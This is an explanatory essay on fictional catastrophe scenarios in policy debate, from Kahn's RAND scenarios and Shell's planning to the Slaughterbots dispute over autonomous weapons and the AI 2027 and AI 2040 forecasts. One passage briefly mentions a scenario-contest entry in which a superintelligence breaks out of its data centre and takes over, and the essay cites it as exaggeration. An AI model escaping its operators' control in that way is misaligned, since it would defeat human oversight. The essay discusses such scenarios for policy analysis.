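# Fictional catastrophe scenarios in policy debate: from nuclear war films to AI 2027

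## What a catastrophe scenario is and how it could affect policy

A catastrophe scenario is a detailed fictional account of a disaster, meant to change how people respond to a real danger. In 1871 George Chesney, a British army officer who thought his country was badly defended, published *The Battle of Dorking*, a story in which a German-speaking army invades England and wins. Campaigners, officials and researchers have since written or staged scenarios about nuclear war, hacking, germ attacks, autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without further human decision once activated) and, most recently, advanced AI. People disagree about whether these scenarios do any good.

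A catastrophe scenario depicts an invented disaster based on a real danger, which excludes both a history of Hiroshima and a film about vampires. The author need not have intended to influence policy. A thriller that a studio made to sell tickets becomes a catastrophe scenario once a senator or a general cites it as a reason to act.

### Herman Kahn and the word "scenario"

The policy world took the word "scenario" from the film business. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that grew out of a US Air Force project after the Second World War. According to the post, Rosten took a slightly dated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film and applied it to his colleagues' stories about future wars. This account comes from a blog, but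 the historian of science Peter Galison lends it some support. His *The Future of Scenarios* (2014) reports that Ted Gordon, a futurist who had worked for RAND, also described the term as borrowed from the movies.

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND in the 1950s, turned the scenario into a method of analysis. He was an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the odds of an outcome by running a process many times with random inputs, but he had come to distrust how his colleagues used such tools. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this distrust to a 1957 RAND survey in which Kahn and Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical uncertainty", which analysts can calculate, from "real uncertainty", which they can't because it comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives. Thermonuclear war involved a lot of real uncertainty. Nobody had fought one, so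 analysts had no record to calculate from, and Kahn proposed using invented cases instead.

A scenario in his sense explains how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. It's easy to write a frightening story that explains only the first, but the second matters a good deal because it sets out the policy options.

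Kahn insisted that scenarios were not predictions. He and Anthony Wiener explained why in a 1967 book, in a passage now online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn had left RAND in 1961 to found the institute). Critics had said that only a paranoid mind could dream up such plots, and that scenarios cut off from reality could mislead. Kahn and Wiener answered the first charge by saying that planners have a duty to think about the many unpleasant ways things can go wrong. They answered the second by saying that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", that nobody yet knows the future reality from which it supposedly departs, and that a bad scenario is an argument against that scenario and not against the method. They valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most plausible course of events, since history often takes turns that most observers would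 have thought implausible.

This seems a fair defence of the method, but it leaves readers with a plausible story and no probability, and they may well supply their own. Kahn refused to attach probabilities, and so did Pierre Wack, who brought scenarios into business planning at the oil company Shell. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, argues for using them. The official doctrine was that planners should treat all scenarios as equally likely, but over more than a hundred projects Millett found that teams and executives drifted towards whichever story they found most interesting. His evidence is a practitioner's recollection, not an experiment, and his clients drifted towards wishful thinking rather than doom. Still, if people are drawn to the most interesting story, a disaster scenario could attract them too.

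### Four forms

Catastrophe scenarios include novels, films, exercises and forecasts. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from judging one form by the standards of another.

A novelist usually claims nothing about likelihood, and can answer anyone who objects that the disaster won't happen by saying it is only a story. That defense is weaker for a future history, a dated account told as if by someone looking back, because readers can check the dates against events. Anyone may read either kind of book, and occasionally a head of government does. The author usually makes the request implicitly, by showing an unprepared country and letting readers draw the moral.

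Film-makers say just as little about how likely their scenarios are, and they reach far more people at once, including people who would never open a policy paper. They also have less room than writers to add that events might have gone otherwise, because a film shows one thing happening. Some include an explicit request. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film made by campaigners about swarms of tiny killer drones, ends with an appeal for action.

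An exercise is a staged crisis in which officials or experts play decision-makers and respond to invented events. Galison quotes one of Kahn's set-ups, in which a nuclear weapon has exploded at an American bomber base near Mobile, Alabama, killing 50,000 people. The location fits an accident or sabotage, and there is only a slight chance that the bomb was an enemy's. What does the President do? The organisers of an exercise claim only that the events could happen. They ask a small, hand-picked group for decisions on the spot, and often publish the lessons afterwards for everyone else.

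A scenario forecast is a story with specific dates that its authors also defend as a possible course of events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, published with several colleagues in 2025. In an interview published by jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said his work differs from science fiction in its intent. Most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, he said, while his team tried to guess what would actually happen; five people worked on it full-time for more than half a year, and more than a hundred others commented on a draft. He called the result a "genuine best guess" but put the probability of exactly that story at "extremely small". Both can be true, because when a great many futures are possible, even the likeliest one can be very unlikely. Readers can easily miss this, and Kokotajlo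 conceded that people sometimes think the authors are more confident than they are.

The first readers of AI 2027 were mostly people who already followed AI, but it soon reached a much wider audience. Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors had written it with no particular lesson in mind, and that their recommendations would come later, as a further branch of the story. He also said that Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

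Different forms of scenario overlap. When the *AI 2027* team reached the stranger parts of their timeline, they stopped writing and ran exercises. In one, the players asked their very capable AIs to build a working lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then check whether the other side was keeping a treaty. The American president also began testing his own people for loyalty, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. Perhaps the best argument for such exercises is that no single author controls the ending. Kokotajlo said that nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before this one.

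Planners in government and business mostly use a set of contrasting futures instead of a single catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an explosion in it, and lists the assumptions behind each scenario. *Europe's Multiple Futures* (2023), from the German foreign policy institute DGAP, has four and declines to label any of them good or bad. Someone who has read ten endings will find it hard to believe that one of them is certain to happen. Sets like these are more balanced than a single catastrophe scenario, but they get less attention and may not be read at all. The DGAP team itself admits that scenario reports often disappear "into a drawer".

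### "Exaggerated but plausible"

A catastrophe scenario can be both exaggerated and plausible. The author selects the worst case, has the defences fail and compresses the timeline, but keeps each step technically possible.

In an extreme example from Galison's history, the US government planned to bury plutonium waste in a salt formation in New Mexico, and the regulator wanted assurance that nobody would dig into it by accident for 10,000 years. Officials hired futurists, who wrote ten short stories about such accidents. The futurists were instructed to consider only ways in which the site could fail, and nine of the stories end with a release of radiation. Because the site was to have a warning monument, they concentrated on futures in which the monument survives and people understand it but don't believe it. The earliest breach is only about a century ahead, in "A Feminist World, 2091",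 where a society that has rejected "masculine" science reads the warnings, dismisses them and mines for potash.

The writers insisted that every scenario grew from something already under way, and they cited real books as evidence. They also said openly that specific detail was useful because it gave "a sense of credibility to the setting". Each step is possible, but together they now read mainly as a list of what worried a group of American futurists in 1989, which is also how Galison reads them.

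A story made up of possible steps can still be unlikely. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from those before it, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from Kahn's Hudson Institute, allows for "relatively implausible scenarios" and calls the resulting distortions justified, because the aim is to focus attention.

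Exaggeration is an error in a scenario forecast, whereas a film-maker can readily admit to it because it was deliberate. Kokotajlo marked down entries to his scenario contest for exaggerating, including one in which life is normal until a superintelligence abruptly breaks out of its data centre and takes over. If *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, exaggerates, it is wrong by the same standard.

### From story to decision

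A story could change policy directly or through the public. On the direct route, a decision-maker reads the story, watches it, plays a role in it or hears about it from an aide, and comes to believe or feel something new. The issue then rises on the agenda and gets staff time, meetings and perhaps money that would otherwise go to something else, and a decision follows. On the longer route, the public encounters the story and officials respond to the public, possibly without having seen or read the story themselves.

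Psychologists have studied how stories change beliefs and feelings, and much of their work concerns narrative transportation, a state of absorption in which readers argue less with a story's claims. In the study of foreign policy, the most developed account is *Synthetic experiences* (Daniel and Musgrave, 2017), which argues that fiction can enter officials' thinking and help them interpret a situation, much as academic knowledge might. Its main example is the effect of Tom Clancy's thrillers in the Reagan and Bush years. In *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018), an editor of the journal that published the paper described fictional narratives as mixing with factual knowledge and crowding it out. Officials may not notice this happening, which makes it hard to document.

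The chain from story to policy can break at any step. A story may raise an issue's salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how important it then seems, without changing anyone's view of what should be done. It may also change that view in a direction its author opposes. Kokotajlo said he worries that AI companies will put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and cite its race with China as a reason to cut corners on safety, and that this keeps him up at night "a bit". The story would then lead to the opposite of the decision he hoped for.

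He responds to this worry by saying that the companies would have done what they wanted anyway and cited some other text. He may be right, but anyone who accepts that defence must also accept that when a government does something the authors like, it might have done so anyway.

### A test of influence

People often claim that a film or a novel changed history. E-International Relations describes a workshop at which twenty scholars of popular culture and world politics began by asking how anyone can know that popular culture matters to international relations at all. Four checks help in judging claims about a particular work's influence.

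- Is there a record of exposure, such as a diary entry, a screening log or a list of participants?
- Did the person state a change of mind, preferably at the time and not in a memoir twenty years later?
- Did the decision come after the exposure, and was it not already in preparation?
- Is there a rival explanation that would account for the decision without the story?

A missing record is stronger evidence against an exercise's influence than against a novel's, because exercise organisers keep lists of participants, while few officials record which novels they read. A case that passes all four checks is still not proven, but it is much stronger than an anecdote.

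Shell is a useful test case for whether scenarios affect decisions. In the early 1970s, Wack's team there wrote scenarios in which an oil glut turned into a shortage and the producers around the Persian Gulf gained enormous power. Business writers have treated this ever since as the method's great success. Shell was certainly exposed to the scenarios, since it employed the people who wrote them, but Fosbrook calls a direct connection between them and any improvement in the company's strategy or finances questionable. Fosbrook suggests that the method may instead owe its fame to a business publishing industry with a stake in selling it. If the evidence is this weak for the best-known case in corporate planning, claims about films' influence on presidents deserve at least as much suspicion.

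### The three views

Defenders of catastrophe scenarios say a vivid story makes people think seriously about dangers they would otherwise neglect. Some critics say vividness misleads people about how likely the disaster is. Others say these stories distract from harms that are already happening, or serve companies and governments that profit from the fear.

The debate over catastrophe scenarios covers a fairly small number of works: *The Battle of Dorking*; *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas; *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer; *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about an engineered virus; Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack; *Slaughterbots*; and *AI 2027*, along with the AI scenarios that followed it in 2026.

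## The dispute over the film Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots* lasts seven minutes and 47 seconds and tells two stories. In one, the chief executive of an arms manufacturer pitches a drone about the size of an Oreo cookie. Once it has a face or another characteristic to look for, it finds the person on its own, flies up to the forehead and fires a small charge into the brain. A swarm could kill one group of people and spare everyone else. In the other story, unidentified attackers use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* describes the British scenes, in which the drones enter lecture halls and target people who had shared certain political posts.

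Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, appears as himself at the end of the film and warns that the technology already exists and that the window to act is closing fast. Russell wrote the film with Matt Wood, and Stewart Sugg directed it, according to the *Slaughterbots* page on shortfil.ms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for it.

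Russell first showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a side event held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups. Government experts from 86 countries were meeting in the same building under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and decide everything by consensus. It was the group's first meeting on autonomous weapons. Some reports credit the wrong organisation for the film, perhaps because the campaign hosted the screening. The introduction to a pair of short essays by Peter Lee and Steve Wright, two British academics, attributes the film to the "Campaign Against Killer Robots". In the campaign's own account, *Report on Activities*, its coordinator Wareham (2018) names the Future of Life Institute as the producer.

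The diplomats were a small part of the audience. The film had more than two million views within six weeks and later passed three million.

### Why Russell made it

Russell (2022) described how he came to make the film. In 2015 he had addressed the Geneva talks as an AI expert and appealed to governments' self-interest. He said that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and the British were much less pleased. That July, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban, and he and his allies decided that they would need more than PowerPoint presentations to win.

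Russell also complained that journalists kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with robots from the *Terminator* films. These images led people to think of the weapons as science fiction, and suggested that the danger was a machine that becomes conscious and hates humans. He wanted a film that showed the actual problem, a cheap device that follows its instructions.

Many of Russell's AI colleagues mistook the executive's pitch in Slaughterbots for a real one. But the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were "discussing science fiction", saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. In 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had also estimated that they were 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most.

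### How campaigners handled science fiction

The campaign had faced the science-fiction problem for years before the film. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, political scientist Charli Carpenter (2016) studied the problem by interviewing leading advocates and observing the campaign's main events. She had noticed that her colleagues often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely looked for evidence of one.

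The campaigners did use science fiction when they wanted public attention. Carpenter cites two posts that Wareham published in 2014. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared in February, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" appeared on 7 May, six days before the first Geneva talks on the subject opened. The phrase "killer robots" also draws some attention by evoking science fiction.

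Campaigners seem to have left the films out when they approached experts and officials. Human Rights Watch recruited Russell by email in 2013, warning that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for combatants and would lack the compassion that can restrain a soldier. In Geneva in 2017, the campaign's members handed out reports on governments' positions and a briefing note on "meaningful human control".

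This restraint didn't protect the campaign from criticism. In a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, Carpenter wrote that the media might be forgiven for using such images as click-bait, but that people had accused the campaign itself of "Hollywood paranoia". At one conference Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours autonomous weapons, criticised the coalition's position as "pathos" and "hype". Another speaker, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*. So at least some of the science fiction at these meetings came from people outside the campaign, and it helped them appear sober by contrast. Carpenter and Kevin Young later ran a survey experiment to test whether such films change public opinion.

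*Slaughterbots* differed from the campaign's approach in substance as well as style. Human Rights Watch had worried that a machine would kill the wrong person by accident. Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic mistake, and the drones in his film kill exactly the people they were sent to kill. That makes the story more frightening, but the story also depends on assumptions about who would order such killings and how they would get the weapons, and Paul Scharre criticized those assumptions.

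### Scharre's four assumptions and the reply

Scharre had helped shape the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons and worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He published his article on 22 December 2017, five weeks after the screening. In the opening, which CNAS reproduces as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote of the film, "As a piece of propaganda, it works great." He thought it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

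Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary that takes his side and quotes him at length, reports that he agreed the technology exists. He objected that the plot also depends on four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there will be no effective defence against them, that governments will be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He called these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst.

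Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) preserves long extracts from their reply.

The four authors pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people. It has a wingspan of 0.6 metres and was already in mass production. It comes with a launcher for several at once, and the company that makes its warhead describes it as "fully scalable". In 2016 the US Defense Department had also released 103 unarmed Perdix micro-drones from three fighter jets, and the drones flew as a swarm. The authors expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous.

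They admitted that the Switchblade is not fully autonomous, because it needs a radio link. Their larger claim was that if drones no longer needed pilots, a few people could launch as many as they could get, whereas an attack with a thousand piloted drones would need a thousand pilots. They concluded that autonomous weapons are "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction" and called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy".

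Autonomy does reduce the number of operators an attack needs, but mass destruction doesn't necessarily follow, because operators are only one of the limits on an attack. Somebody still has to manufacture the drones, transport and launch them, supply the data that identifies the victims, and get them past any obstacles. The argument accounts for these requirements only with the word "potentially". Scharre had also asked whether governments would build such drones *as* weapons of mass destruction. The reply offers less on this question. It shows that governments build small drones to kill soldiers and says that an owner could easily turn them on civilians.

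Scharre criticised most harshly the film's suggestion that people would be helpless against small drones, which he called a "farce". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare them, and he thought even chicken wire would defeat the film's drones.

Russell and his co-authors cited the Blitz in reply. The British had as strong a motive as anyone to invent countermeasures quickly. Yet after 40,000 bomber sorties against major cities, Russell and his co-authors wrote, the defences were at most 1.5 per cent effective, worse than nine months earlier. One historical case doesn't prove much about drones. The two sides were also addressing different questions. Scharre said that countermeasures exist, while Russell and his co-authors asked whether anyone should be confident of soon getting cheap ones that cover a wide area. Both could be right, since chicken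 wire over a window doesn't protect a person walking to work. But the reply defends a weaker claim than the one in the film, where a voice warns that the drones "cannot be stopped".

**Keeping the weapons from terrorists.** According to the reply, commercial manufacturers could probably make the drones for less than the cost of an AK-47, and Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion was "probably enough to buy millions of weapons" (two million at $1,000 each). This assumed that the weapons would be available on the black market, which was the point in dispute.

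Scharre's own position is also awkward, because he thought governments could keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands but wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". That supports his case against a ban, since no treaty can remove hobby drones from the shops, but it also implies that he expected terrorists to have crude autonomous weapons. The remaining disagreement is over how much worse a factory-made swarm would be than a home-made one, and it would probably be much worse.

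Scharre doubted that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. Russell and his co-authors replied, in effect, that autonomous weapons coordinate themselves. A state can attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft, but a non-state group could reach that scale only with autonomous weapons. On this view, an arms race shifts power towards those least restrained by treaties and trade. The reply deals well with coordination once the drones are in the air, but it doesn't explain how a clandestine group would store and launch thousands of them unnoticed.

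Lee, one of the two academics mentioned above, had also questioned in his essay why terrorists would bother with such weapons. He noted that killers in Rwanda murdered 850,000 people in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools, and that terrorists in Europe had killed dozens with ordinary vehicles. Wright, who supports a ban, thought the film was best seen as a wake-up call rather than a realistic portrayal. He argued that a ban would at least keep governments from building stockpiles that might leak.

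Much of the dispute is about whether the film's plot requires terrorists. Scharre read it as a story about terrorists, which requires all four assumptions. Russell describes the attacks in the film as "unattributed". If a government carried them out, the plot doesn't require weapons to leak or terrorists to be competent. The case for a treaty requires even fewer assumptions. In his 2022 essay, Russell imagined a swarm that kills every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, and a state's ability to do this would be reason enough for many people to want the weapon banned. But Russell and his co-authors also defended the terrorist scenario, for which they had the least evidence.

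### What has happened since 2017

Small armed drones have become devastating weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The Arms Control Association's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, which otherwise expresses serious concern about them, reported that they remained largely under human control. In November 2026, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* reported that militaries are adding more autonomy, but that public information often doesn't establish how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

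The best-known possible case of a fully autonomous attack took place in Libya in 2020. A UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, each about the size of a dinner plate, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. Russell treats this as proof that the weapons are real. The attack came only three years after the Russian ambassador had said they were a generation away. But the quoted words don't make clear whether people or the drones chose the targets, because "remotely engaged" is ambiguous.

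Governments do produce small lethal drones, as the reply to Scharre predicted, and they use them mainly as battlefield weapons, as Scharre's objection would suggest. Nobody has publicly fielded the cookie-sized killer drones shown in the film. Three years after its release, a sceptic in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted this and suggested that such drones are "really not so easy or useful". The lack of public deployment is weak evidence for that, since a state that wanted the drones for massacres probably wouldn't announce it.

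The most relevant event for the arguments about defences and terrorists is the September 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes how 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed advanced air defences and halved the country's oil and gas output. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility. If their claim is true, an armed group without a recognised state obtained military-grade weapons and coordinated 25 of them against a well-defended country, so two of the things Scharre thought far-fetched happened within two years. But the drones were probably not fully autonomous, and 25 weapons is far fewer than thousands. The attack shows that such groups can be dangerous without autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show what autonomy would add.

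Defences also matter to the scaling argument because one that works against a single drone can work against a whole swarm. Russell notes that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Sending extra drones makes up for faulty ones, but not for a closed window or a jammer, which would stop all three for the same reason. Each side therefore has an incentive to keep adapting.

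Terrorist use of autonomous swarms remains a prediction. War on the Rocks found that armed groups had used swarms only sparingly. In 2026 the UN human rights office was still warning that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to these groups.

### The Geneva talks after the film

In late 2021, shortly before the convention's Sixth Review Conference, the Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*. It showed further attacks on civilians and repeated the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That round of negotiations also failed. Russell predicted soon afterwards that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote.

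He was partly right. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and in October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed the 2026 resolution's call to negotiate an instrument. But General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the negotiations stayed in Geneva.

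The Seventh Review Conference met there from 16 November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

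The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This mandate is stronger than the one they had in 2017, which let them do little more than keep talking, but it falls short of the binding treaty by the end of 2026 that the UN Secretary-General had asked for. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that a diplomat from one of the countries that want new law found the result disappointing but thought it could have been much worse. It also mentions observers who think that states should prepare to negotiate outside the UN framework.

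### What the film achieved

Judging the film's influence starts with establishing who saw it, and the screening is unusually well documented. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) lists the campaign's side event for 13:00 to 15:00 on 13 November, and Wareham confirms that Russell screened the film there. Which officials attended is less clear. The only official whose reaction Russell reports in any detail is the Russian ambassador, who was not persuaded.

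Brazil, Iraq and Uganda all called for a ban for the first time that week, bringing the number of countries in favour to 22, but the film probably didn't influence Brazil or Iraq. They spoke on the Monday, in a general debate that Wareham places in the morning, before the screening. The film had come out online just beforehand, so a delegate could have watched it early, but governments don't usually settle a position on a weapons treaty overnight. Uganda spoke on the Friday and could have been influenced, but neither Wareham nor Russell suggests that it was, and neither names an official who reported a change of mind.

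The group's decision to meet again in 2018 also came after the screening, but it was already in preparation. States kept the mandate they had agreed in December 2016, and the campaign criticised them for merely renewing it.

Support has grown since then, from 22 countries that wanted a ban to about 100 that want binding rules, which is a slightly different demand. Nobody can say how much the film contributed, because the growth has several other possible causes. The Red Cross, the Pope and the Secretary-General have all pressed for rules, campaigners have lobbied governments since 2013, and delegates have seen what drones do in Ukraine.

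The film's effect on publicity is much better documented. Wareham called it "central in generating a slew of media coverage" during the two weeks of meetings, and Russell noticed that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in news illustrations, which was close to what he had wanted. The title also entered the political vocabulary, and Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry* records an American presidential candidate using it in 2020. Russell deserves credit for drawing this attention to the issue, although Scharre complained that the film was "very much science fiction", the label Russell had hoped to get rid of.

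It is harder to see how publicity could have produced a treaty in Geneva. Russell cites a poll in which 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But under the consensus rule any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, and the members that objected had the most to give up. In 2022 he concluded that policy advocacy, public outreach and small meetings of experts had "all yielded little progress so far".

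## The case that scenarios help people take neglected dangers seriously

*Slaughterbots* got a lot of people thinking about autonomous weapons, and defenders of catastrophe scenarios count that as an achievement even though no treaty followed. They argue that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves investigation, that writing events out in order exposes gaps in a plan, and that stories help people notice more kinds of harm.

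### A small chance of a very large loss

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) applies a rule from risk management to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The rule is that "the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought people forget this rule because it has no slogan as handy as "correlation is not causation", so he proposed his title as one. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

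The rule also affects who has to prove what. Price takes this point from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room checks many people for heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one can be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If wrongly dismissing a danger could lead to eight billion deaths, people who want to dismiss it need much better evidence than people who want to look into it.

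Suppose, for illustration, that a new technology has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 800,000 deaths, even though the technology will almost certainly kill nobody. If an investigation had a one per cent chance of finding a way to remove the danger, it would save 8,000 lives on average, which would justify a large research budget. The same calculation doesn't justify banning the technology, since a ban would have drawbacks of its own and might also cause deaths.

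Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI that threatens the species. At that limit, the expected loss would still be 800 deaths. But he doesn't say what corresponds to a flight, which could be a year, a new model or the whole future of the technology. The limit means something very different in each case.

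Price argues that risk managers rarely have good numbers, in reply to the objection that nobody can calculate such probabilities for AI. Nobody had run large trials of the space shuttle before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, warned that cold weather made it too dangerous. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?", and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Price argues that doing nothing about a warning is also a decision, so people have to work with whatever estimates they have.

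The other objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand action by inventing a big enough disaster. This is a particular problem for catastrophe scenarios, because a competent novelist could invent a story in which almost any technology kills everybody. Price answers by relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and he names Stuart Russell as someone nobody could call fringe. He adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answers the objection, but it also makes his rule less necessary, because if the chance is several per cent, ordinary caution is enough to justify an investigation. The argument then depends mostly on whether those experts are right, and Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides.

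Price's argument gives people a reason to examine a danger, though he never mentions fiction. A scenario can help them examine it by describing a particular way things could go wrong. Because *Slaughterbots* had a plot, Scharre could identify four assumptions in it, and his opponents could then answer them one by one. A general warning about killer robots would have given both sides less to argue about.

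### Writing events in order

AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast AI, once ran a workshop where people wrote stories about the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part, told jasmi.news that participants understood the task in two ways. Some described a day in the life of an invented character in, say, 2035. He and others started from the present and wrote a timeline with dates.

Kokotajlo prefers scenarios written as timelines. He said that "most fiction is dangerous to learn from" because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. Writing a timeline also requires explaining how each year led to the next, which someone describing a single day in 2035 can skip.

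Writing a scenario that he published in 2021 made him consider what would happen once everyone was talking to chatbots. People would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, companies might train them to give dull approved answers, and users would then demand more personality. While at OpenAI he wrote another scenario, never published, in which one company pulls ahead. He realised that its rivals would then have a reason to call for safety regulation, because it would slow the leader down. Both ideas are fairly simple, but he says he wouldn't have had them otherwise. A dated forecast also lets others hold its author to account, and he thinks this is partly why so few experts write one.

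In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is doing what its incentives suggest. A writer who can't reach a good outcome this way has probably found a flaw in the policy.

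Many of the group's examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. One is a proposal that the government retrain workers who lose their jobs to AGI, as governments have done before. Someone writing this as a story would have to say which jobs the workers move into, and the AI may soon be able to do those too. Another is the claim that America must reach AGI before China. The group quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who asks "Then what?" China would start a crash programme to catch up, and America would have perhaps a year's lead and no plan for using it.

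The best example is a problem the group itself had underestimated. Its members were writing a story in which America and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that codes better than any human. They realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back and added, earlier in the story, an emergency programme to develop it, and changed what they wanted governments to do now. A specialist in arms control would probably have asked about verification without writing any fiction, and the group doesn't compare its method with ordinary policy analysis. Still, its members had thought about AI policy for years and hadn't given the problem enough weight until the plot required it.

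How a policy fares also depends on the scenario its critics choose. The AI Futures Project tests legal liability for AI companies in the world of *AI 2027*, where the leading American company must decide whether to keep using an AI it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability doesn't help there, but it might help a lot in a scenario where criminals misuse AI and the courts still work. The group accepts this and says that arguing over which scenario is more plausible is part of the point. It also says that passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good.

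The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a much longer story published in July 2026, applies the method to a whole strategy. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which America and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build something decisive. The treaty therefore has a deadline, which someone who merely called for "an agreement with China" could easily overlook. Alexander says the plan should serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something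 else, voters can ask whether it would lead to as good an outcome.

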